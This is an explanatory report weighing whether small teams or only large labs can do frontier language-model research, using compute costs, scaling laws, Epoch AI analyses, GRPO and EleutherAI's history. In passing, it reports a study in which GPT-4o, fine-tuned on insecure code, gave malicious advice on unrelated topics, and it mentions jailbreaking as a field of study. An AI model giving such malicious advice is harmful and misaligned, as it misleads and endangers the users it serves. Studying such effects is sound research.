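# Can small teams and individuals do frontier language-model research, or is it confined to large labs?

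## What frontier language-model research is, and what it costs

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and current models have billions or trillions of them. Such models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier models are the most capable at a given time, and most of them come from a few companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Researchers disagree about how much anyone outside those companies can still contribute, partly because they dispute facts, such as how much computing past advances needed, and partly because people use "frontier research" for different activities, whose costs differ by a factor of many thousands.

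### How developers make a language model

Work begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. Developers track progress by how far the loss falls. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because models split text differently, researchers comparing them often convert the loss to bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode one byte of the text.

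Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A developer can also train on a stronger model's outputs, a shortcut called distillation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan adds that the loss, which does not depend on reinforcement learning, can still forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

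Some developers publish their models' trained parameters. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them and train them further without paying for the pretraining.

Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication; they also use the word for the hardware that does the calculating, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. More compute buys a lower loss at a rate that is surprisingly regular, and a scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to that regularity. A common form is

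L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, and researchers estimate all five constants from a set of training runs. Published fits put α and β at around 0.3, so a model with ten times the parameters halves the middle term and leaves the other two alone. Progress by scale alone is therefore expensive. It is also predictable, which lets a developer fit the curve to small, cheap proxy runs and estimate what a large run will achieve before paying for it.

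### Three meanings of "frontier research"

People who say that only large labs can do frontier research are often thinking of training a model that matches the best existing ones. Anthropic did this in 2026 with some of its Claude models. The developer of such a model has to pay for every stage from pretraining to post-training, at the scale its competitors have reached.

Frontier research can also mean inventing a method that the best models adopt. The standard example is the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017 and that nearly every leading language model since has used in some version. Such a contribution can be measured by its compute efficiency gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. The inventor doesn't have to train a frontier model, but someone who does must adopt the method, and that can be hard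 to confirm from outside. Muon, a newer kind of optimizer, illustrates the stage before adoption. *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on pretraining small models with less data, describes Muon-style updates as a promising alternative to Adam, the established optimizer. Good results in small models make a method a candidate for use in the best models but don't show that those models have adopted it.

A third kind of work discovers something important about how these models behave. In 2025 a group that included Jan Betley and Owain Evans fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, and the resulting model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. The group used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, without having the model's parameters. Work like this requires access to a strong model, which costs far less than making one.

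Success at one of these is weak evidence of ability at the others. Discovering an odd behaviour in GPT-4o doesn't show that a small team could have trained it, and a company can train an excellent model using only methods invented elsewhere.

"Large lab" here means a developer that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year on compute. A small team is anything from one person to a few dozen people without that kind of budget. Small teams' budgets range from about $1,000 to tens of millions of dollars, so a claim about what they can do means little without a budget figure.

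### The compute and price of a training run

A simple rule gives the compute for pretraining:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. To learn from the token, the training program works backwards through the network, calculating how the error depends on each parameter and each intermediate value, which takes about 4 more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, so only those parameters count.

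In 2026 Hugo Vergnes trained a language model with 3.85 billion parameters on 65.3 billion tokens for $998. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run used about 6 × 3.85 × 10⁹ × 65.3 × 10⁹, or 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

At the other end, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, which produced xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 330,000 times the compute of Vergnes's run. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

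The qualifier "known" matters because the leading labs mostly keep these numbers secret, but Anthropic disclosed some information on December 4, 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes post-training. Most of that year's Claude models therefore used less than about 66,000 times the compute of Vergnes's run. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", and thinks they probably did.

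A frontier run is therefore tens or hundreds of thousands of times as large as a $998 run, depending on the model. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, so compute alone is a poor guide to how much two models differ in capability.

Turning FLOP into dollars takes three more numbers: how fast a chip can calculate at best, what fraction of that speed the run achieves (its utilization), and the rental price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use

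cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assume that an Nvidia H800 chip used for pretraining has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, runs at 15% to 35% utilization, and costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those values, a run the size of Vergnes's would cost about $1,800 to $8,500. The actual bill was only $998. Newer chips, less precise arithmetic, higher utilization or a cheaper rental could each explain the difference.

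Other low-budget projects suggest that the figure is unusual but not extremely so. *Speedrunning GPT3* describes CloverLM, a 4-billion-parameter model whose developers aimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 on standard multiple-choice tests. It took around 1,600 hours on Nvidia's B300 chips, with most of the arithmetic in a 4-bit format, and the main run cost an estimated $5,600 to $10,000. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's teaching project, nanochat, is cheaper still. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that four hours on eight rented H100s, at about $24 an hour for the set, produce a model that can just about hold a conversation, and that twelve hours produce one slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019.

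At Vergnes's price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $66 million and the Grok 4 run about $330 million. These are crude extrapolations, but they are roughly in line with reported costs. Willison (2025) published a statement from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, cites Epoch AI data in *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026) in which several models passed $100 million within a year. By its own count, most other useful models cost between a few thousand dollars and a few tens of millions. These include base models such as the two in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), which cost roughly $0.5 million and $4 million.

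### What the price of a run leaves out

Before the final training run that produces a released model, a developer tests ideas at several scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated the final run's share of research spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from stock-market filings and calculated the cost of the released models with the formula above.

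| Developer and period | Spending on compute for research and development | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These developers therefore spent roughly four to ten times as much on compute to arrive at their models as published prices for training runs suggest. These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. The percentages also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so their share of FLOP may be smaller.

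Large developers do much of this exploring with series of smaller runs. Microsoft (2026), in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, requires every decision to be testable through "data-driven ladders" and experiments that change one thing at a time. The final pretraining run used 30 trillion tokens, about 460 times as many as Vergnes used. Small tests can mislead, however, and the developer then also pays for a large run that went wrong. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a project in which some promising small-scale results failed to carry over to the full model, and the team restarted a run after 1 trillion tokens, about 15 times Vergnes's entire training set.

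Denain and Wu infer that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, someone who learns the answer from published papers, rumour or distillation could reach the same result for much less. Companies behind the frontier should then devote a larger share of their spending to final runs. MiniMax's spending fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. Any such saving would help those who want to match an existing model more than those trying to invent a new method, who have to pay for at least some failed experiments because nobody has yet published the answer.

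All of this is for research alone, and labs also need compute to serve their customers. Their total budgets have grown very quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Who has the compute

Academic researchers have very little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Public programmes do lend some researchers time on shared machines. That year, industry produced nearly 90% of "notable" AI models, and Epoch AI identified none that originated in academia. Epoch AI counts a model as notable for reasons such as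 a record result on a recognized test, a high number of citations or wide use, so the figure mostly reflects who trains prominent models and does not show where the methods used in them came from.

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide. Even if an academic's four GPUs were all H100s, OpenAI would have had more than 400,000 times as much compute. This ratio overstates the gap between individual researchers, because OpenAI's chips also serve hundreds of millions of users and its staff share the rest.

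OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, especially for Google and Meta, whose labs share chips with the rest of the company. Likely uses of the remaining compute include the recommendation systems behind social media feeds, work by smaller developers, open-weight models and AI for biology. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from cloud companies. A small team can rent from the same market, but it can't afford a hundred thousand GPUs at once. Renting costs about $3 per GPU-hour on the nanochat figures, although Epoch AI notes that prices rose by around 30% during 2026.

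Much published research needs only modest computing power. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models, most of them language models, accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. In their wider collection, which also included several hundred rejected or withdrawn papers, academics led 4,851 papers and industry researchers 1,425. The GPU figure is uncertain because only about one paper in six stated a number, and 46% of the surveyed authors whose answers the team could check reported using more GPUs than their papers indicated. Getting a paper accepted is also much easier than developing a method used in the best models or making an important discovery about their behaviour.

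Nearly half of the papers dealt with inference, meaning the use of finished models, and another 36% with post-training. Only 13% concerned pretraining, and those papers used significantly more GPUs. Researchers worked most often with the open-weight Llama models, which Meta, a large lab, had already paid to pretrain.

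## The case that it is confined to large labs

In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told students at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, not to work on large language models (LLMs). According to VentureBeat, he said the technology was "in the hands of large companies" and "there's nothing you can bring to the table." He suggested they work instead on systems without LLMs' limitations.

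Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had been just as discouraging at an Economic Times event in India in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist and former Google vice-president, asked him about the prospects for an Indian start-up building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Altman replied that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" (Dixit, 2023, *'Taken out of context'*). He added that start-ups shouldn't try, that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both.

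### What LeCun and Altman were claiming

Altman's remark concerns the first sense of frontier research, training a model that matches the best, and he meant it more narrowly than it sounded. After CP Gurnani, chief executive of India's Tech Mahindra, publicly accepted the "challenge", Altman replied that the question had been about competing with OpenAI on $10 million, which he still thought wouldn't work. In the same reply, reproduced by DailyAI, he called this "the wrong question" and said the right one was what a start-up could do that nobody had done before. He had "no doubt" that Indian start-ups would contribute something new. That leaves room for small teams to invent methods or make discoveries, although he mentioned neither. Back in India in February 2025, he said the remark belonged to a particular moment in scaling, but he still thought staying at the frontier of pretrained models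 was expensive, according to Storyboard18.

Altman seems to have been right, at least about $10 million. At the price per operation that Hugo Vergnes paid for his $998 model, that sum buys about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4, with nothing left for experiments. If a start-up gave final training runs the same 10% to 23% of its compute budget as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, its final run would be 150 to 350 times smaller than Grok 4's. The gap was smaller in 2023, when frontier runs used far less compute, but each operation also cost more.

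LeCun's claim is broader. Taken literally, "nothing you can bring to the table" rules out all three kinds of frontier research, but his reasons don't support a claim that broad. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs*, he wrote that the models were too limited to lead to human-like intelligence and that big companies were already devoting enough effort to them. The second reason applies somewhat to a student who hopes to match Meta's models, or to find a training method before Meta's staff do. It applies much less to someone studying how the models behave, because one more observer can notice something that everyone else has missed. Some people who objected on X made the related point that there was still more to learn about LLMs, and VentureBeat's examples include prompting and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its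 own rules). Others suspected LeCun of discouraging competitors, since Meta was building LLMs. He answered that he was telling students to "compete with me", since he worked on the next generation of systems himself.

LeCun has kept to his other reason, the limits of the models. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025 ruling out human-level AI from "just scaling up LLMs". He has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that builds "world models", systems that predict how a situation will change after a given action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he dismissed the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence as "complete BS". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that LLMs could pass the bar exam and write code but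 were "completely useless" for data from video and industrial sensors. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul that October that the next breakthrough would not come from LLMs, though he thinks they excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable.

LeCun's argument is about which research is worth doing. If he is right, LLM research is a waste of resources for large labs and small teams alike, but small teams may still be capable of it. His own alternative is also expensive. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) puts AMI's first funding round at a reported $1 billion, a hundred times the sum that Altman thought too small.

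### Why a shared improvement leaves the gap alone

Neither man explained why a clever team couldn't make up for its lack of hardware. The most careful attempt to explain this is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay about Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models. By its figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined. The essay's question is whether a lab with a tenth of the compute can use it efficiently enough to compete.

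Efficiency can substitute for hardware. If a lab finds a way to reach the same performance with half the compute, it has in effect doubled its supply of chips. The gap that matters between two labs is therefore

gap = (C_rich / C_poor) × (e_rich / e_poor)

where C is the compute each lab has and e is how efficiently it uses it, relative to some common starting point. Suppose the richer lab has 10 units of compute, the poorer lab has 1, and both start with an efficiency of 1. A new method then triples the efficiency of both. The poorer lab can now do what used to take 3 units, but its rival can do what used to take 30. Only a difference between the two gains changes the gap, as these made-up cases show:

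| Poorer lab's gain in efficiency | Richer lab's gain | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 10× |
| 3× | none | 3.3× |
| 3× | 6× | 20× |
| 10× | none | 1× |

The poorer lab must be ten times as efficient as its rival to catch up. Epoch AI considers three ways it could do this: inventing better methods and improving data faster than the richer labs, copying their innovations, and exploiting their models, mostly by training on the outputs. It examines whether each one helps the poorer lab much more than the richer one. Only the first could put the poorer lab ahead, since the other two depend on what another lab has already achieved. Catching up would still make it easier to overtake later.

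A standard scaling law gives some idea of how a tenfold gap in compute affects model quality. Suppose the exponents for model size and data are both 0.3, and a lab increases both in proportion to the square root of its compute. The part of the loss that scale can remove is then proportional to compute^−0.15, so it is about 1.4 times as large for the lab with a tenth of the compute. Equal gains in efficiency preserve that ratio but shrink the absolute difference, because both labs move closer to the loss that no amount of scale can remove. This may weaken the argument, but how much depends on how differences in loss translate into differences in what the models can do, and nobody has a simple formula for that.

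### Inventing faster

A lab short of compute has some advantages in inventing new methods. It has to be economical, and it risks less by trying an unproven design, because a failed run wastes less than it would at a lab whose runs are many times larger. Epoch AI gives two examples from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same question.

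Epoch AI still thinks the richer labs probably invent faster. One reason is that language-model research seems to take many experiments, since only a small share of spending goes to final training runs. A lab with ten times the compute can try ten times as many ideas, or the same ideas at ten times the scale. Scale matters because some innovations, such as the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger runs. A rich lab would gain more from such a method even if a poor one invented it, as in the table's third row.

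The spending figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that well-funded labs think experiments are worth paying for, but not that the most valuable ideas came from the expensive ones.

Large labs also attract researchers with higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The richest labs also hire researchers away from their rivals, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Pay doesn't fully predict where good ideas will come from, since many people choose a university or their own project for other reasons. But a small team that wants to hire several experienced people is at a greater disadvantage than DeepSeek.

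OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI concedes in a note that inventing these may not have required much compute, but considers it significant that labs with a lot of compute invented them. Those labs also employed many of the best researchers, however, so this record doesn't show whether the compute or the people mattered more. If it was the people, similar researchers elsewhere could do similar work on a modest budget.

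### Copying what works

Methods are hard to keep secret because researchers talk to one another and change employers, and outsiders can often reconstruct a method from public information. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to make others work on it.

The essay's best example of a small team doing this comes from biology. Within seven months, academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, while knowing only the outline of its design. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2 and slightly less than Vergnes's $998 language model. But AlphaFold 2 was small by the standards of language models, so the academics didn't have to make up for a tenfold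 difference in compute.

Language models offer a closer parallel. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. DeepSeek's version, R1, performed about as well as OpenAI's on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. At Vergnes's price per operation, R1's compute would cost less than $3 million, well under Altman's $10 million. That figure excludes experiments and staff, however, and Epoch AI warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

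Copying also helps rich labs. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Large labs read the academic literature, and poorer labs are especially easy to copy when they release their models openly. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction, and many leave universities for industry.

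Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Frontier training compute has recently grown by roughly 50% every three months, so the frontier would have advanced before the copy was ready. Even with copying, MiniMax and Z.ai have still had to pay for experiments.

For a sense of scale, Epoch AI cites an estimate from research on innovation in other industries that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor stand-in for compute efficiency, so the estimate is weak evidence. The two-way flow of ideas is a better reason to doubt that copying closes a tenfold gap.

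### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation is the one route that clearly favours the poorer lab, because the lab with the best model has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab approach the frontier across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, and on narrow abilities with much less than that. If it cut the compute needed by a factor of four, and only for the poorer lab, a tenfold gap in compute would effectively shrink to two and a half times.

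Epoch AI doubts that it would shrink much further. A student model far smaller than its teacher loses some of the teacher's abilities, and may do better on well-known tests than in general use. A model probably also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, and that takes compute. The leading lab can also keep its best model private or sell it only to chosen customers.

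Epoch AI concludes that a lab with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models might change that. It says its evidence is limited. Studies of distillation are hard to combine because some measure savings in data and others measure savings in parameters. Nobody outside the companies has good figures for their total compute over time, so Epoch AI has to judge the trend from individual training runs, and the largest runs don't always produce the best models. It suspects that Grok 4, for example, was inefficient for its size. Some Chinese developers may also prefer to sell a slightly weaker model at a lower price than to build the most capable one.

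Modestly different guesses could also change the verdict. If distillation gave the poorer lab a fivefold advantage, copying gave it another twofold, and the two gains multiplied, they would close the tenfold gap. Epoch AI thinks both effects are smaller than that, and they probably overlap, but the evidence doesn't rule out gains that large, so the question is still open for companies the size of MiniMax or Z.ai.

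### A five-person team

The essay's "compute-poor" companies are not small. Z.ai spends enough on research compute to count as a large lab in this report, and MiniMax is not far below that level. A five-person team has far less. A team's $1 million compute budget for the third quarter of 2026 would have been about a ten-thousandth of Anthropic's nearly $10 billion. A team spending $40 million a year, near the top of the range for small teams, would have spent about a thousandth as much as Anthropic that quarter.

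Counting only research compute would narrow the gap, but not by enough to matter. After a fourfold saving from distillation, the team with $1 million would still be 2,500 times behind. A factor of two could decide the contest between Z.ai and Anthropic, but it would not change the outcome here. Epoch AI's argument is therefore stronger against a five-person team trying to train a model that matches the best than against the companies it was written about.

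Much of Epoch AI's argument favors small teams if the goal is to invent methods rather than to overtake richer labs. Epoch AI asks whether poorer labs can innovate faster than richer ones, which they would need to do to overtake them. A small team that wants to contribute only has to invent one method good enough for the best models to use. Because rich labs copy published research, a new method benefits everyone equally, which keeps a poorer competitor from pulling ahead but is also how a small team's method would reach the best models and improve the field. The claim about experiments still applies. If a method's value only becomes clear in large runs, a team with $1 million may be unable to tell a good idea from a bad one, or to persuade a large lab to spend its own compute finding out.

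The argument barely applies to research on how models behave. Betley and Evans's group needed only paid access to GPT-4o for their experiment, not an efficiency advantage over OpenAI. The point about private models comes closest to an objection, because a lab that withholds its best model to prevent distillation also prevents outsiders from studying it, however little compute the study would take.

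## The case that small teams can do it

People who think LeCun was wrong hold one of two views, and they often defend one with evidence for the other. The strong view is that a small team can do frontier research without a large lab, from having an idea to testing it and showing that it works. The moderate view is that small groups demonstrate ideas on modest models, and richer organisations find out whether those ideas still work at scale. Both views are mainly about inventing methods and discovering how models behave, and neither implies that five people can train a model that matches the best.

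### Simple ideas, and what it took to test one

Sean Goedecke (2025), in *We are in the "gentleman scientist" era of AI research*, compares the field to early astronomy and chemistry, when amateurs made real discoveries. He thinks the success of language models has opened up many easy questions. He imagines a toy car powered by rubber bands that matches a combustion engine if the bands are soaked in maple syrup. Professionals would rush to study it, but an amateur could also usefully check whether a longer soak helps. He would expect the easy questions to last about a decade.

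His main example is GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from DeepSeek. When a model practises on maths problems, the training program has to judge how good each attempt was, and a correct answer means more on a hard problem than on an easy one. An older method, proximal policy optimization, handles this by training another model, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt will go. The critic is typically about as large as the model it judges. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same problem many times, and each attempt gets the score

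A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more probable and the others less so. Suppose there are 64 attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only four are right, each of those scores nearly 4. If sixty are right, each scores about 0.26. If all 64 fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs problems that the model can sometimes solve.

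Dropping the critic saves memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the training program then has to hold two copies of the model instead of three, although researchers often use many more attempts per problem than with other methods.

Goedecke says you wouldn't need to be a professional researcher to think of this idea. He also points out that it wasn't entirely new. Researchers discussed related ways of setting a baseline in 1992, and in 2016 others successfully used a model's own outputs to set one. He thinks DeepSeek's discovery in 2024 was that the idea works very well on language models. But that weakens his case, because even if anyone could think of the idea, finding out that it works on language models takes a language model and some compute.

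In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on code, trained it on another 500 billion tokens, mostly mathematical, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions. They then applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each. On MATH, a test of competition problems, GRPO raised the model's score from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4's 52.9%.

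The GRPO stage in Goedecke's example was small, even though DeepSeek is a company with large clusters. Attempts were capped at 1,024 tokens, so one pass through the questions produced no more than 9.4 billion tokens. Generating, scoring and learning from them takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about half as much as Hugo Vergnes's $998 run. Chips generate text inefficiently, so the stage would cost more than that comparison suggests, but many small teams could afford it. Even the 500 billion tokens of extra pretraining took only about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost $25,000 to $120,000 at the prices and utilization that Denain and Wu assume.

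DeepSeek's resources mattered more for the earlier work. The company had paid for the original code model, and the team sifted 40 billion web pages to build its maths dataset. It also ran a series of comparisons on a smaller model, most of which used at least three-quarters as much compute as Vergnes's entire run. The resulting model was unusually good at maths for its time. None of the other open models in the team's comparison, some ten times larger, scored above 38% on MATH without tools. An outsider with the same idea would have had to try it on a weaker model. A small organisation could have assembled a similar team, however. The paper has eleven authors, and the first three worked on it as interns, with affiliations at Tsinghua and Peking universities.

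Outsiders now have much better models to start from. All the experiments in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), a follow-up study, ran on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, which costs about $24 an hour to rent, based on the nanochat figures. The researchers used small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series and DeepSeek, and adapted training code published by Hugging Face. This is good evidence for another part of the strong view, that open models and code give small teams a base to work from, though that base depends on companies continuing to release models.

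GRPO is weaker evidence about adoption because DeepSeek invented the method and used it in its own later work, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to try it.

Goedecke's other examples need no training. Anthropic's "skills" are little more than text files and scripts that give a model instructions for a task, and "recursive language models" are models that can use code to examine their whole prompt. He also mentions that users playing with OpenAI's o3 discovered it could work out where a photo was taken. The skills example came from a large lab, so it shows that the idea was simple but not that outsiders find such ideas first. The o3 example supports the strong view better, at least for research on how models behave.

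### Scarcity and risk

Another argument is that people with little compute have to find efficient methods. The researcher Sebastian Ruder gives several examples of efficiency gains in *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs*, a December 2023 essay in NLP News. In 2012 an experiment used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a year later three servers with four graphics processors (GPUs) each were enough. A method for automatically designing neural networks first took at least 32,400 GPU-hours, and just over a year later a version of it took less than 16 hours on one GPU. Ruder's examples from language models include FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step of the transformer, and LoRA, which lets people fine-tune a large model on a single GPU by training only a small number of added parameters.

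In the two older cases, the expensive version came first. Both show that a breakthrough soon becomes cheap enough for others to study, which helps small teams but doesn't put them ahead of large labs. Ruder concedes that large labs can also scale up the efficient methods, and that the largest models would remain the most capable in the near term.

Sara Hooker, in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, puts more weight on small models now often beating much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But a small model can still be expensive to train if the developer uses far more text, and Llama-3 8B came from Meta, a large lab. There is also a selection effect in stories about labs that found clever ways around a shortage of compute, because hardly anyone hears about the labs that had the same shortage and got nowhere.

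The argument about risk comes partly from people who have worked at large labs. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to do research he called ["hard to do at OpenAI"] (The Decoder, *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*). In a later interview, he said that all the major labs were refining the same transformer technology (The Decoder, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*). He attributed this to competition for users, rigid divisions between teams, and salaries so high that researchers would rather not risk their jobs.

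Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar complaint to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. He thought research needs some compute but not necessarily the largest amount, while anyone who wants to build the best system benefits from having much more.

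Neither man is a good example of a researcher with a small budget. SSI had raised $3 billion. Tworek's work on reasoning models also shows that a large lab can make a risky bet that pays off, though he joined OpenAI when it had about 30 employees and thinks it has changed since. People outside large labs also have reasons to avoid risky research. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who left a PhD in AI safety, describes academics crowding into fashionable topics because they need publications and grants. Independent researchers may be freer if they have another source of income.

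### What EleutherAI's volunteers built

EleutherAI is the best historical test of the strong view. The group formed on the chat platform Discord in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, *EleutherAI*, 2022). Anyone could join, and nearly all discussion was public.

| Release | What the volunteers released | How it compared |
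|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | The Pile, over 800 GB of text from 22 sources | OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | Largest public models of their type, apart from one that performed badly |
| June 2021 | GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters | Similar to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters | Largest public English model, but about a ninth the size of the full GPT-3 |

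EleutherAI trained its models on other people's hardware. Google's TPU Research Cloud lent the chips for the earlier models, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided GPUs for the largest one without payment. EleutherAI (2021) told its members that in return it would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", publish the model, and try to make a smaller version that was easier to run. Other donors included Stability AI and Lambda Labs.

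Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, trained their model on 96 A100 GPUs. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, the run took roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's total. That would cost around $33,000 at Vergnes's 2026 price per operation. At the speed the team reports, the run would have taken the whole cluster more than seven weeks of continuous use. By then several companies had announced models with over 500 billion parameters, so EleutherAI never trained a model that matched the best.

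The team also had little room for trial and error. It couldn't search for good training settings at full size, so it estimated the learning rate from the values OpenAI had published for two sizes of GPT-3. A programming mistake made each layer's structure slightly different from what the team intended, and nobody noticed until it was too late to restart. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake was harmless.

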